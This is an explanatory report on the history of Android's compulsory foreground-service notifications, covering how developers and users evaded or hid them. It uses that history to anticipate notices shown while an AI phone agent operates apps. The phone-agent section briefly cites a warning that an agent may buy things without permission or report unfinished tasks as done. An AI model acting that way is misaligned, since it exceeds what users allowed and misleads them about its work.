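# Android's compulsory background-work notifications and what they predict for notices that an AI agent is operating the phone

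## Background services, notifications and phone agents

Some apps on Android, Google's operating system for phones and tablets, need to keep working after the user switches to another app or turns the screen off, for example to play music, upload a file or record a route. Since 2009 Android has required any app that does such work under the system's protection to show a notification for as long as the work lasts. In 2026 Android phones began to show a similar notification when an AI system operates the user's apps in the background. Under the older rule, developers evaded the requirement, users hid the notifications, and Google tightened the requirement and later loosened it. That history is probably the best field evidence on how people treat a compulsory notice of this kind.

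A runner, for example, opens a run-tracking app, taps Start, locks the phone and puts it in a pocket. For the next hour, the app has to keep taking location readings with the screen off.

### Why Android kills apps that are off screen

A phone has limited memory and a small battery, so Android decides how long each app keeps running rather than leaving that to the app. Every app normally runs in its own process, a running program with its own share of memory. When memory runs short, Android kills processes to free some, in an order set out in Google's developer documentation. The process behind the app on screen is the most protected. Next comes what the documentation calls a visible process, which does "work that the user is currently aware of", and then a process that runs an ordinary background service. Cached processes, mostly apps that the user opened earlier and left, are the least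 protected. Android keeps several of these in memory because switching back to them is quick, and it kills them whenever it needs the room. On a phone in normal condition, it kills only cached processes.

For most apps this does no harm. A recipe app that Android has killed can reopen at the same recipe, provided its developer saved the state properly. Smyth (2018) wrote in *Effective foreground services on Android*, a post on Google's developer blog, that "there is nothing wrong with becoming a cached app". But it is a problem for the run tracker. Once the runner locks the phone, the app has no visible screen, and without further steps it drops into the cached group. If Android then kills it, the recorded route will have a gap. Even if Android doesn't kill it, a cached app on Android 13 or later may get little or no processor time.

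An app can avoid this by starting a service, which Google's *Services overview* defines as an app component that can carry out long-running work in the background and has no user interface. Starting a service moves the app out of the cached group, but this doesn't give enough protection to an app tracking a run. Android may demote a service that has been active for 30 minutes or more, and many people take longer than that to run ten kilometres. The system can restart a service that it has killed, but the app will not have recorded the part of the run in between.

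The tracker needs a foreground service, which is a part of an app that keeps working when the app is off screen and must supply a notification. Despite the name, the app is not in front of the user, but Android ranks it almost as highly as if it were, in the visible group, and rarely kills it. This leaves less memory that Android can free for other apps. *Service API changes starting with Android 2.0* (Android Developers Blog, 2010) shows a device with 114 MB of memory in 25 background processes that the system could kill at will, and another 32 MB in three processes that it had to keep. Every foreground service moves an app from the first group to the second, so Google has good reason to want few of them.

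Smyth gave four conditions for using a foreground service. The task must be immediate, it must be important enough that it has to finish, the user must be able to perceive it (most often because they started it), and it must have a definite start and end. Tracking a run meets all four, and Smyth listed location tracking for exercise among his good examples. He called passive location tracking, where an app follows the user's whereabouts all day, a bad use, and pointed developers to other tools that deliver location updates less often. Both apps may read the same sensor, but the runner starts and ends the recording.

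When the runner taps Start, the app asks Android to start the service. On current versions, the service then has five seconds to declare itself a foreground service and supply a notification. This report calls this required notification the service notice. Android displays it while the service keeps its protected status. When the runner taps Finish, the app stops the service, Android removes the notice, and the process drops back down the ranking.

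### Where a notification appears, and which rules bind an app

A notification is a message that Android displays outside the app's own screens. According to Google's *About notifications*, it first appears as a small icon in the status bar, the strip along the top of the screen. Swiping down from the status bar opens the notification drawer, which lists each notification with its text and any buttons. Since Android 5, notifications can also appear on the lock screen, where the user decides how much detail they show. The runner can wake the phone at a traffic light and read the distance without unlocking it. She sees nothing while the phone is in her pocket, so a notice can be displayed without making the user aware of anything.

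Android supplies the notification's layout and the app's name, and the developer writes the title and text. Google suggests that a fitness app show the distance covered, but a less scrupulous developer could write something vaguer. Smyth told developers that the title and description must accurately describe what the service is doing, but an operating system can't easily check whether they do.

A service notice is normally an ongoing notification, one marked as describing something still in progress. Until Android 13 and 14, users usually could not swipe such notifications away.

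Users do have other means of control through notification channels, which Android 8 introduced. A channel is a category of an app's notifications that the user can silence or switch off separately. The run tracker might have one channel for the run in progress, another for weekly goals and a third for messages from friends. Before Android 8, a runner tired of messages about goals could only change the settings for the whole app. Each channel also has an importance level, which determines whether its notifications make a sound and have an icon in the status bar. The developer chooses the initial level, and the user can change it. Under the rule in Smyth's post, developers may make service notices silent but may not give them the lowest level, at which a notification has no status bar icon and appears only when someone opens the drawer.

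A new Android rule seldom reaches every app at once, because some rules depend on an app's target version, the Android version it declares it was built for. Google divides the changes in each release into those that affect every app on a phone running the new version and those that affect only apps targeting it. The run tracker is subject to both kinds. Google requires an app whose foreground service uses location to declare the service as a location service, but only if the app targets Android 10 or later, so two trackers on the same phone could be under different rules. By contrast, a limit introduced in Android 16 on background jobs that a foreground service starts applies to every app on a phone running that version, whatever the app's target.

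Developers can avoid a new rule by staying on an old target version, but Google Play limits how long they can do so. Under Google's published policy, from 31 August 2026 new phone apps and updates must target Android 16, and existing apps must target at least Android 15 to stay available to new users on newer phones. Developers can ask for an extension to 1 November. A tracker that its developer no longer updates can keep working under the older rules for people who already have it.

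### What a service notice is for

The Android Developers Blog gave two reasons for tying protection to a notification. The user should be "aware" (the blog's own quotation marks) that the service is running, and should know how to stop it. Dianne Hackborn, who wrote the change to Android's code, gave much the same reasons in her description of it, *Fix issue #2047139*. She wrote that the notification lets the user "know about and control" the service.

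The run tracker shows why these two jobs should be kept separate, though people often treat them as one. Suppose the runner forgets to tap Finish and drives home. If she glances at the drawer and sees a distance of 19 kilometres, she learns that the app is still recording where she goes. She can stop it from there only if the developer added a button. Smyth's guidelines required some way to cancel the work, but allowed it to be part of the activity itself, so that stopping a song can also stop the service that plays it. If the notice has no such control, she has to hunt through the app for one. A Stop button, in turn, is of little use to someone who cannot tell from the text what will stop.

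In the ranking described above, Android protects a foreground service on the assumption that the user knows about its work, and the notice is supposed to ensure that they do. If the runner never sees the notice, or has hidden it, the service can keep its protection even though the reason for it no longer holds.

The third effect is on the developer. A permanent notification takes up space and may irritate people, so a developer who has to show one has a reason to ask whether the background work is worth it. CommonsWare's *Notifications, Foreground Services, and Android 4.3* (2013), by a publisher of books for Android programmers, described an exchange in which an app becomes hard to kill but has to display a notification. On this account, the requirement was expected to help confine foreground services to the apps that truly need them. How far Google intended this is less certain. The 2010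 blog post does not mention deterrence, but Hackborn's description opens with the complaint that developers were seriously abusing the old method, which required no notification. A compulsory notification would be an odd response unless she expected it to deter some of them.

Compulsory notifications do seem to put some users off, though there is little evidence of how many. In a programming forum post, *Isn't there any way to keep a service in the foreground state*, 0CrimsonScythe0 complained that most users of his app were uninstalling it because of a notification they could not cancel. This is one developer's impression, and he gave no figures. *Ember* (2026), which describes a messaging app that works without central servers, lists the persistent notification and battery use among its design's drawbacks, and concedes that these may keep the app from spreading beyond users who care a great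 deal about privacy. The app's designers accepted the notification because they saw no other way to receive messages without an outside company's push service.

CommonsWare sorted foreground services by how long they last and who started them, and its categories suggest that the notice burdens roughly the right apps. A service that finishes a quick transaction shows its notice too briefly to bother anyone. The runner, having tapped Start, understands why the tracker's notice is there and may even be glad of it. The notice most affects services that try to run forever, which Google most wanted to discourage. Smyth said that needing to run permanently is a sign that a foreground service is the wrong tool. Ember is harder to judge, since it has to listen for messages all day and arguably has a good reason to. The notice discourages developers from background work in proportion to how much users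 dislike the notice, which is not quite the same as how unnecessary the work is.

The third effect therefore works against the first two. A notice deters developers because it annoys users, but annoyed users will look for a way to get rid of it, and then it no longer informs them or gives them a button to press. If Google makes notices easier to live with or easier to remove, they will also deter developers less.

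### Phone agents

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out a task by operating apps on a phone. Suppose the runner ends up far from home and asks one to book a ride. Google's *Android Computer Control*, which documents the part of Android built for this, describes how the agent captures an image of the ride app's screen, infers what to do next, sends a simulated tap, swipe or piece of text, and then repeats the process. The ride app runs on a virtual display in the background, so the runner can use her phone for something else but can't see what the agent is doing. An agent notice, a persistent sign that a phone agent is at work, has to make up for what she can't see. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a brief look may be enough to tell whether a task is running, waiting for input or complete, but it is a position paper with a prototype and no user test. The notice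 can perhaps leave out the agent's reasoning, which participants in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) found most helpful after the agent had run, not during the run. A purely visual notice would fail some people, since the blind and low-vision participants in *Morae* (2025) wanted clearer real-time feedback on an agent's progress and results. The runner would also want to know what the agent has done in her name. Google's help page for its own agent, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, warns that the agent may buy something without permission or report a task as done when it is not. She would also need a way to stop the agent or take over from it, which Google's own agent notices offer.

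An agent notice therefore serves the same two purposes as the run tracker's, with more to report and more that can go wrong if nobody reads it. Whether a notice can serve those purposes depends on how developers and users respond to the rule. The tracker's developer may look for a way to keep the protection without showing the notice. The runner may switch off the notice's channel after a week, leave it in the drawer and stop noticing it, or see that the app is still recording on the drive home and let it run. Each later change to Android's rules bears on whether apps show a compulsory notice, whether users keep it, or whether they act on it.

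## 2009 to 2016: the notice becomes compulsory and apps evade it

### Protection without a notice

On the first versions of Android, an app such as a run tracker could keep running in the background without showing a notification. Its service called setForeground(true), and Android then treated the app's process almost as if the app were on screen. According to the Android Developers Blog, this made the process practically impossible to kill. Google had always intended developers to show an ongoing notification as well, but that took a separate call, and Android did not check whether the app had made it.

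Google had not advertised setForeground() much, because most apps had no good reason to use it. But late in the development of Android 1.6, Google's engineers saw more and more apps misusing it. It was too late to change that version, so they dealt with the problem in Android 2.0, which came out in October 2009.

When Google deprecates a call, it usually tells developers to stop using it but leaves it working for the time being. Hackborn went further and made setForeground() do nothing. According to a comment in Android's code, in a copy hosted by the e Foundation, Google had analysed many badly performing phones and found that apps abusing the call were increasingly part of the trouble. It chose to expose those apps to being killed rather than let whole phones slow down. The same release changed how Android restarts services, but Google let apps built for older versions keep the old behaviour.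 The blog post mentions no such exemption for setForeground(), so an old run tracker on an upgraded phone would have lost its protection, with no error message to alert the runner or the developer.

Some of the strain on memory that worried Google came from bugs. Android sometimes killed a service partway through a task and restarted it once memory was free. The restarted service received no new instruction, so it sat idle and never reached the code that would have stopped it. Android 2.0 let developers choose what should happen after Android killed a service. One that checks the network every 15 minutes can stay stopped, since the next alarm will start it again. A notification rule could do little about such bugs except make them easier to spot.

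### How startForeground() works

Hackborn's replacement, startForeground(), combined the two calls. A service can no longer ask for protection without handing over a notification in the same request. For the run tracker, the sequence is as follows:

1. The runner taps Start, and the app calls startService(), which asks Android to keep the service running. The documentation in the e Foundation's copy of the code warns developers not to skip this call, since startForeground() only tells the system "to keep it running harder".
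2. The service calls startForeground() and passes two things: a number that identifies the notification, and the notification itself, with whatever title, text and buttons the developer has chosen.
3. The ActivityManager, the part of Android that keeps track of running services, gives the process its protection and posts the notification on the app's behalf. Android also flags the notification as one that represents a running service.
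4. The runner taps Finish, and the service calls stopForeground(), which gives up the protection and can remove the notification at the same time. The service itself goes on running, unprotected, until the app stops it.
5. When the service ends, Android removes any service notice that is still showing.

Google's post included code for developers whose apps also had to run on older phones, which lacked the new startForeground() call. On those phones, the app had to ask for protection and post the notification separately. When the work was over, it had to take the notification down before giving up its protection. In the opposite order, Android could kill the app between the two steps, and the notification might stay up after the app had stopped running. With startForeground(), the system manages the protection and the notification together. Google wrote that it could now "guarantee" a notification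 for as long as the service was in the foreground.

That guarantee depended on the notification the app supplied. Android handled some broken notifications by crashing the app that posted them. But the ActivityManager posts a service's notice on the app's behalf, so Android tried to crash the ActivityManager and brought down the phone's core system process. Daniel Sandler, another Android engineer, described the problem in *Fix crash when startForeground posts a broken Notification* and changed the code so that the app would crash instead. When a notification had other defects, Android ignored it without crashing anything, and the service kept its protection.

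### The Running Services screen

Android 2.0 also gave users a screen called Running Services. Google admitted that users previously couldn't see what was running on their phones. Other companies had already released "task killer" apps. CommonsWare recalls that the first ones appeared within a month or two of the T-Mobile G1, the first Android phone, which went on sale in October 2008.

The screen, under Applications in the system settings, listed running services by process, with each process's memory use and each service's running time. Google's example showed three services. One from Google's chat program had run for 3 hours and 55 minutes, since the phone was switched on, in a process using 6.8 MB. Another, from the phonebook app, had run equally long and used 4 MB. The third, a keyboard from an outside developer, had been in use for about 4 minutes. A line at the bottom gave memory totals,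 which Google's post called "some obscure numbers". It showed 38 MB of free memory, along with totals for the killable and protected processes described earlier.

Tapping an ordinary service opened a dialog with a button to stop it. Tapping the keyboard opened the keyboard settings instead, because Android itself was using it. Google preferred this screen to the task killers because it stopped only the service, while the task killers forced the whole app to quit, which could break the app. Google told developers to expect that users might stop any of their services at any time.

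The screen had one advantage over the notice for detecting hidden services, because Android compiled the list itself and a service should have appeared there even if its app had supplied no usable notification. But the runner would have had to suspect something first and then look in the settings. Google presented the screen as a way to find out why a phone was slow, mainly on cheaper models, and a small service that recorded her location all day would not have slowed the phone enough to make her check. Google did not put a comparable list within easy reach of the notification drawer until 2022.

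### Which apps had a reason to hide the notice

Some developers learned to give startForeground() an invalid notification. Android accepted it and protected the service, but nothing appeared on the phone. CommonsWare reported the problem to Google in 2012, when the trick was already common knowledge on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Google never acknowledged the report, though CommonsWare assumed that Google already knew about the problem.

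The three kinds of foreground service that CommonsWare distinguished also help to explain who would bother:

| Kind of service | Example | What the notice means for the user |
|---|---|---|
| A short transaction | Sending a file | It disappears before it can annoy anyone |
| Work the user started | Playing music, recording a run | It makes sense, and offers a way back to the app to stop the work |
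| A service meant to run forever | Watching for the screen to turn on or off | It never goes away, and the user may not know why it is there |

A developer gains little by hiding a notice that lasts ten seconds. A music player's notice is useful to the listener, so hiding it makes the app worse. Developers have a strong reason to evade the rule only when a service runs permanently, and CommonsWare thought many of those services were unnecessary. It wrote that some developers insisted on watching the screen to optimise some behaviour, and it suspected that few had measured whether this achieved anything. It allowed for exceptions such as third-party internet-calling apps, which have to wait for calls.

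The apps known to have broken the rule only partly fit this pattern. Android Police's *Android engineer explains why some apps suddenly have persistent notifications* (2013) named Network Monitor Mini Pro, whose developer soon corrected it, and a monitoring app does sound like something that runs all day. But the apps that caused Google trouble during testing were Audible, Pandora and TuneIn, which play audiobooks, music and radio. Playing audio is the standard example of work that the user starts, so these apps could have shown a suitable notice. Perhaps they kept their services protected when nothing was playing, or their developers found a permanent icon ugly.

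Other developers may not have known their apps were using the trick. When a strange notification turned up in his app, Lammertsma (2013), in *Persistent notification of running app on Android 4.3*, traced it to RoboSpice, a third-party code library he had built into the app, which had made the call for him. Android Police thought the trick well suited to snooping, but added that apps that weren't malicious used it too. Hostile use of background services became a bigger concern for Google from 2018. The evidence from 2013 points more to convenience and carelessness than to malice, although nobody seems to have counted the apps involved.

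### Android 4.3 posts its own notice

Google first planned to crash apps that supplied an invalid notice to startForeground(). When a test version of Android 4.3 did this, Audible, Pandora and TuneIn stopped working. *Fix issue #8436951 JB-MR2* (Hackborn, 2013) dropped the plan on 21 March 2013. Hackborn wrote that Android would now "show a notification for it anyway that we make up", and added, "You get what you deserve." Reporting on her public explanation that July, Android Police said Google had dropped the plan because there were too many such apps to crash them all.

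Crashing the apps would have hurt their users first. Someone who updated a phone and found that Audible no longer opened would probably have blamed Android. With a substitute notice, the app kept working but had the permanent notification that its developer had tried to avoid. As Hackborn put it in the explanation that CommonsWare quotes, "the app doesn't have incentive any more to do this". CommonsWare, which disapproved of these apps, also thought the substitute notice was better than crashing them.

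The first version of the substitute notice used the app's icon but kept any layout the app had supplied, so an app could still hide the notice by supplying an invisible layout. Sandler's *Clean up language in forced foreground service notifications* discarded the app's layout. It also changed the title to the app's name followed by "is running", and the line below to "Touch for more information or to stop the app."

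This was an early case of Android writing a service notice itself, though only as a penalty. The notice was reliable but told the user very little. A run tracker's own notice could give the distance and time, but Android's substitute could state only that the app was running, because Android had no information about what the service was for. The substitute did mention stopping the app, which many developers' own notices did not. In *anyone get notifications when a app is running*, a user named mattatwar1 was puzzled by the new message and asked whether other people were seeing it too. In *Audible in 4.3, getting 3 notifications all the time*, a user complained of three identical notices that stayed until he closed the app, though he was running a modified version of Android, which may have contributed.

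### Objections, and what developers did next

Developers complained in the comments under Hackborn's explanation. CommonsWare had little sympathy with them but raised two objections. First, users could no longer have a protected service without a notice, even if they wanted the service and did not need reminding. Second, the rule probably covered every foreground service, however small. CommonsWare said one could argue for showing a notice only when a process used more than 1% of the phone's memory.

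Hackborn's stated aim was that the user should know what was going on, and a service can record someone's location all day in very little memory. The exemption would have made sense only if the notice's sole purpose were to save memory. The complaint about lost choice seems stronger. CommonsWare's own answer was that developers should offer the choice inside the app, with a checkbox that let the user decide whether protection was worth the notice. It also told them to fix the bugs that had made them want protection.

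Lammertsma described the substitute as "public shaming", and Android Police likewise expected embarrassment to make developers comply. There is some sign that it did. In *Notification bug on 4.3*, a discussion that Ribs85 (2013) started, one user said that the notices from several of his apps had stopped within a couple of days because the developers had updated the apps. He didn't say how they had fixed them. An app could have started supplying a proper notice, given up its protection, or found another way to hide. In an email that a user posted in mattatwar1's discussion, another developer promised to "fix it ASAP", but "it" could have meant the app's behaviour or the notification.

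Some people clearly wanted to hide the notification itself. By 16 August 2013, less than three weeks after the Android Police article, a programmer commenting on Lammertsma's question had suggested a possible way to do it. Someone else recommended a tool that let users who had unlocked full control of their phones choose which ongoing notifications to suppress. The substitute notice made evasion harder and more embarrassing, but both developers and users still wanted to be rid of it.

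### Users lose the power to block, and get it back

Before Android 4.3, users could hide a service's notice by unticking the "Show notifications" checkbox on the app's settings page, and the app kept its protection. One user of Tasker, an app that automates tasks on the phone and so runs all the time, objected to an icon that did nothing "except keeping an application alive" (Berka, 2013, *Tasker notification icon*). Another user told him about the checkbox, but unticking it removed the notice from the drawer as well as the status bar, and also hid the useful notifications he had set Tasker to send. He would have been content to lose only the icon and keep the notice in the drawer.

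In Android 4.3 the checkbox stopped working for service notices, including proper ones. On Android 4.2.2, Ribs85 had hidden the notice from a call-control app he valued. When he updated his phone, the notice came back although the box was still unticked. Ticking and unticking the box again removed the notice, but a user in mattatwar1's discussion found that such changes were lost after a restart. Unticking the box probably cleared the current notice but did not stop Android from posting the next one.

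Judging from the code, users seem to have lost the ability to block service notices by accident, though CommonsWare thought the loss was connected with the substitute notice and one reply to Ribs85 insisted that Google had done it on purpose. Android had been blocking some of its own messages about unlocking a SIM card. Sandler's change, *Do not block notifications or toasts for SYSTEM_UID or PHONE_UID*, fixed this by letting through everything the system posted, and it went into the branch of the code that became Android 4.3. The ActivityManager, which is part of the system, posts every service notice, so Android would have treated the run tracker's notice as a system message and ignored the runner's checkbox.

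The repair supports this reading. Sandler's change, *Allow the user to block notifications for foreground services*, kept the SIM fix but made Android check which app a notice belonged to rather than which part of the system had posted it. The title strongly suggests that Google did not want service notices to be impossible to block.

The repair most likely reached phones with Android 4.4, at the end of October 2013. In the Tasker discussion, a user with an Android 4.4 phone reported in August 2016 that unticking the box had made the icon disappear. This report is consistent with Sandler's change but is not conclusive on its own, because unticking could also hide a notice for a while on Android 4.3. If the date is right, Android users could not block a service notice for about three months.

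From then on, the run tracker's developer had to supply a notice that Android could display, but the runner could hide it. Android continued to protect the service even after she hid the notice.

The requirement on developers still had loopholes. On 1 August 2016, *Fix issue #29506774* (Hackborn, 2016) closed one that let a foreground service run without its required notification. If two foreground services in the same app shared a notification, Android could remove it when one of them no longer needed it, while the other kept running with its protection intact. An app could have done this by mistake, as Lammertsma's did with RoboSpice, and its users would have had no more warning than if the developer had intended it.

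## 2017 and 2018: more notices, and how users got rid of them

### Android 8 stops ordinary background services

Until 2017, an app could do a lot of background work in an ordinary service without showing a service notice. Android 8.0 (Oreo) ended this in August 2017 for apps that targeted it. In its guide to the change, Google again gave the load on the phone as the reason.

Under the new limits, an app that leaves the screen can keep starting and running services for several minutes. Android then treats the app as idle, stops its ordinary services as if the app had stopped them itself, and blocks it from starting new ones. An app is exempt for a few minutes when it handles something the user can see, such as an urgent push message or a tap on one of its notifications. A run tracker built on an ordinary service would fail to record most of a ten-kilometre run.

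Google recommended scheduled jobs for most of this work. Its example was an app that checks whether friends have shared new photos. The app gives Android a job, and Android wakes the app from time to time to run it, so the app doesn't have to keep a service running to check the server. Android can shift the timing somewhat, which matters little for photos but a great deal for an app that keeps a smartwatch connected or carries all the phone's internet traffic through a VPN (a virtual private network, which encrypts the traffic and sends it through another company's computers).

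For those apps, the obvious choice was a foreground service, which the limits did not affect. While an app has a foreground service running, Android counts the whole app as being in the foreground for the purpose of these limits, so its ordinary services can run freely too. CommonsWare's *Long-Running Background Tasks* (2017), the slides for a talk to developers, called the foreground service the "simple solution", but acknowledged that it would not please "foreground foes". Location apps had a further reason to switch, because Android 8 gave background apps less frequent location updates. Android Developers' *Background location limits* told developers who needed more frequent ones to bring the app on screen or start a foreground service, and only the second is possible for a runner whose phone is in her pocket.

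Developers could delay the notice by keeping an old target version, but users could apply the limits to any app from the settings. CommonsWare's slides described the limits as covering apps targeting Android 8 "and anyone the user chooses to blame".

Google also had to change how foreground services start. Previously an app started an ordinary service and then promoted it, but in Android 8 an idle app could no longer start an ordinary service. Android 8 therefore added startForegroundService(), which an idle app could call as long as the service showed its notice within five seconds. Otherwise, Android stopped the service and declared the app unresponsive. CommonsWare's *ACTION_BOOT_COMPLETED, IntentService, and Android 8.0* (2017), written while Android 8 was still in testing, reports that a service could finish its work within a few seconds without ever showing a notice, although Android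 logged a fatal error for the app. This loophole was too brief to be useful for tracking someone all day.

### Two notices for the same service

Android 8 also introduced a second kind of notice, a system-drawn indicator, whose words Android wrote and the app could not change. The run tracker still had to supply its own service notice, but in some circumstances Android now added a second one with the words "is running in the background".

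Journalists gave different accounts of what triggered the system notice. Android Police wrote that Android showed one for each app running in the background. How-To Geek wrote that it appeared when an app was running in the background and using up the battery. Gadget Hacks interpreted it as Google calling out poorly written apps. If the first account were right, the notice would have been almost permanent on most phones. The second would have required Android to measure each app's power use before deciding whether to show it.

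Android's code supports none of these accounts. Hackborn, in *Work on issue #36891897*, stated the aim as making sure that foreground services "can't hide themselves". The check works as follows:

1. The ActivityManager keeps a list of the apps that have foreground services running and attaches the list to the system notice.
2. The part of Android that draws the notification drawer goes through the list and looks for each app's own service notice. A notice counts only if it is showing at more than the lowest importance level.
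3. If every app on the list has a notice that counts, Android hides the system notice. If even one app lacks one, Android shows the system notice with the full list of apps.

Sandler, who wrote the second and third steps, explained in *Hide redundant foreground service notifications* that an app's own visible notice was enough to satisfy "the requirement that the user be informed". The check does not involve battery use. Google's engineers nicknamed the list "Dianne's Dungeon", after Hackborn.

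For the runner, assuming that no other app is hiding a service, the rules worked out like this on Android 8.0:

| The tracker's own service notice | What the runner sees |
|---|---|
| Showing normally | The tracker's notice only |
| Set to the lowest level by the developer | The tracker's notice at the bottom of the drawer, and the system notice |
| Switched off by the runner | The system notice only |

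Hackborn added the second case to the official developer documentation. In her change, *Add documentation for MIN notification interaction with fg services*, she warned that a foreground service is supposed to be something the user cares about, so giving its notice the lowest importance makes no sense and would lead Android to show a more prominent one. She told colleagues in a note, "Don't do this, you won't get what you want."

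The rule explains why particular apps kept turning up in the complaints. Developers of apps that run all day had good reason to choose the lowest level, because it kept the icon out of the status bar. Briar, a messaging app, still did this at the end of 2018. Briar Project's *Check whether ongoing notification's priority and importance need to be increased*, an entry in its list of pending work, records that the app's notice used the lowest priority and that its channel was set to no importance. Many VPN and password apps had probably made a similar choice before Android 8, so users who were used to seeing nothing now saw a permanent message from Android.

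The third step also meant that an app showing its own notice could be listed because another app had none. Android Central's *How to hide 'Apps are running in the background' notification on Oreo* complained that the notice told the writer only that his music player was playing music and that he still used a Pebble, an early smartwatch. Music players normally show their own notice, so perhaps only the Pebble app lacked one and Android listed the music player along with it.

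When the runner tapped the system notice, it opened the settings page for the app it named, or a list of apps if it named several. The notice had no Stop button, but it was still more useful than the substitute in Android 4.3, because it could name several apps at once and led to settings where she could do something about them.

Users also could not switch off the system notice on most phones, a restriction Android had not imposed since its short-lived ban on blocking in Android 4.3. The runner could still switch off the tracker's own notice, but Android then showed the system notice in its place.

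### An app for hiding the notice

Complaints reached the press within about two weeks of the release. On 6 September 2017, Android Authority's *Annoyed by that “running in the background” notification on Oreo?* (2017) reported that the notice could be extremely frustrating for people with smartwatch apps, VPNs and password managers. The same day, 9to5Google's *Here’s how to kill Android Oreo’s annoying ‘running in the background’ notification* (2017) called it "a great idea in theory" but clutter in practice. Android Police mentioned users of the password manager LastPass and of Tasker, the automation app whose permanent icon had already annoyed people in 2013. In November, Mac1048 asked on a Sony forum, in *Android system notification*, about a notice that seemed to come from the antivirus program AVG. Another user had the same trouble with Avast, another antivirus program.

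All of these apps have to keep running to do the job their users installed them for. Nobody in these accounts reported discovering an app they had not known was running. Such discoveries may have happened and gone unreported, because someone who found and removed an unwanted app had no reason to write to a forum about the notice.

The September articles were mainly about Hide "running in the background" Notification, a free app by a developer who used the name iboalali. Snoozing a notification hides it for a set time and then brings it back. Android Police explained that the app snoozed the system notice for an extremely long time. Tasker users had already worked out how to do this with a script, but the new app needed only a couple of taps.

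Snoozing seems to have worked on notifications that couldn't be swiped away because it was a separate function with no exception for ongoing ones. According to its help page, FilterBox, another notification app, can dismiss ongoing notifications only on Android 8.0 or later, and only with the system's snooze option turned on. Android 8.0 therefore introduced both the system notice and a way for other apps to remove it.

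To snooze another app's notifications, the hiding app needed what Android calls notification access, which the user had to grant in the settings after reading a warning. An app with this access can read every notification on the phone, including the text of private messages and the login codes that banks send, so users who hid the background notice this way gave a stranger's app a view of much of their private correspondence. A user in the Sony discussion also pointed out that the hiding app itself had to run in the background.

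The risk from this app was probably small. Android Central noted that its source code was public, so readers could check it. BetaNews' *Hide 'running in the background' Notification app for Oreo does exactly what you'd hope* reported that the app needed only notification access, which suggests that it could not send anything over the internet itself. But few people read source code before installing an app, and someone searching for a way to hide the notice could have picked a less safe one.

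The app at first worked only on phones set to English, but the developer kept improving it through the autumn. APKMirror's *Download Hide"using battery"Notification v1.6vc96 APK* (2017), a page on a site that archives Android apps, lists 72 languages for the version of 1 December 2017. By then users could also choose which apps to hide the notice for, so someone could hide it for a VPN and still see it for other apps.

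AppGoblin's *Hide"using battery"Notification*, a page on a site that tracks app stores, puts the total at about 214,500 installs, with roughly 6,400 people still using the app each month. That total is respectable for a single-purpose tool, but it covers more than eight years and includes people who tried the app once and removed it. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people had the notice. If 100 million phones ever showed it, the installs would equal about 0.2% of them, and if 10 million did, about 2%. The figure also excludes anyone who used Tasker instead or, later, Android's own switch.

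In June 2018 the same developer released a more general tool that could also hide other apps' permanent notifications. AppGoblin's *Hide Persistent Notifications* lists about 8,200 installs for it, roughly 1/26 as many as for the earlier tool. People may have minded the system notice more than other permanent notifications, but the general tool also got less publicity, and users needed it less because they could already turn off most apps' notices through those apps' notification channels.

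### Android 8.1 changes the label and adds a switch

Google relented within months, and a test version of Android 8.1 let users turn the notice off. It also reworded the notice to describe an app as "using battery" instead of running in the background. A single code change, *Let the foreground service channel be blocked*, did both and renamed the notice's channel from "Apps running in background" to "Apps consuming battery".

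The switch was hard to find. Android Authority's *Android 8.1 lets you disable those pesky "App is running in the background" notifications* listed eight steps, through a hidden list of system apps to an entry called Android System. According to 9to5Google, users could also press and hold the notice until a switch appeared. Android Police found that Android 8.0 had the same switch, but Google had locked it in the "on" position. Owners of Google's new Pixel 2 phone could already use it, because their version of 8.0 included some of 8.1's settings. Android Authority warned that Google sometimes removes features before the final release, but Gadget Hacks confirmed that the finished version of Android 8.1 still had the switch.

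After this change, Android users could get rid of the system notice without giving another app access to their notifications, which was a clear gain for privacy. But the runner could also switch off both the tracker's notice and Android's while the tracker kept recording her location with full protection.

Android's switch was also less selective than the hiding app. Android Authority thought that pressing and holding the notice would hide it for one app. The code makes this unlikely, since all apps shared a single channel for the notice and the switch turned off the whole channel. A user who hid the notice about her VPN would therefore also miss notices about an app she had never meant to leave running.

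The new wording may have been an attempt to give people a reason to care. Most users know what it means to run out of battery, whereas "running in the background" describes something they can't see. According to a comment beside the old label in the code, the terms are also confusing because an app "running in the background" in this sense has a foreground service. But Google changed only the wording. Android still showed the notice when an app's own service notice was missing, so users could be warned about an app that used hardly any power but not about a power-hungry app with a proper notice.

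The hiding app's developer kept updating it after the change, renaming it to match the new label and adding support for Android 10 and 11 in August 2020. APKMirror's *What's new in Hide"using battery"Notification* shows that in the last version, from March 2022, the developer told people on newer versions of Android to stop using the app. Google eventually abandoned the system notice. The code that displayed it was already switched off when Onuki deleted the notice from Android in *Remove service related dead code*.

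### Developers had less choice than users

The same rules applied to KDE Connect, a free program that links a phone to a computer. In May 2018 a user asked on the project's mailing list how to remove a status message that stayed in the notification area whether or not his phone was connected. He was told that Android 8 required background apps to show a permanent notification, and that the project had just introduced it for people testing the new version. A bug also made the phone sound or vibrate every time KDE Connect woke up. The developers said they would fix that, "but unfortunately we have to keep the notification".

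The reply suggested that users hide that one notification through its channel. This could work well on Android 8.1, but on 8.0 it would probably have triggered the system notice instead, which the reply did not mention.

Another user then asked whether people on older versions of Android could choose to disable the notice. Vaca (2018), one of the developers, replied in *Disable permanent status notification* that this might be worth doing, or that the project might disable the notice on every version before Android 8, and asked whether anyone was willing to look into it. KDE Connect's developers had nothing to conceal, and their users knew the app was running because they had set it up to connect to their computers. The developers showed the notice because Android required it, and would happily have dropped it wherever Android did not. This is only one project, but it fits Google's decision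 to enforce the rule in the system rather than rely on developers to agree with it.

Google also continued to give users more power than developers to hide notices. Reynolds's *Bump the importance of foreground service notis* made Android raise a service notice from the lowest level to the next one up, unless the user had chosen the lower setting. In the tests that came with the change, when an app created a channel that was already blocked and used it for a service notice, Android unblocked the channel and displayed the notice, but it displayed nothing if the user had blocked the channel. Briar's settings would no longer have hidden its notice after this change.

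This left a less obvious way to hide a service. Suppose the runner has switched off the tracker's channel for weekly goals, and the developer then puts the service notice in that channel. Her decision about goals would also hide the notice that the app is recording her location. Hackborn's *Work on issue #77931346* addressed such cases by making the first service notice in any channel appear, whatever the user or the app had set before. If the runner then switches the channel off again, Android leaves it off. Hackborn titled the change "The notification that should not be named appeared", which presumably refers to the unpopular system notice.

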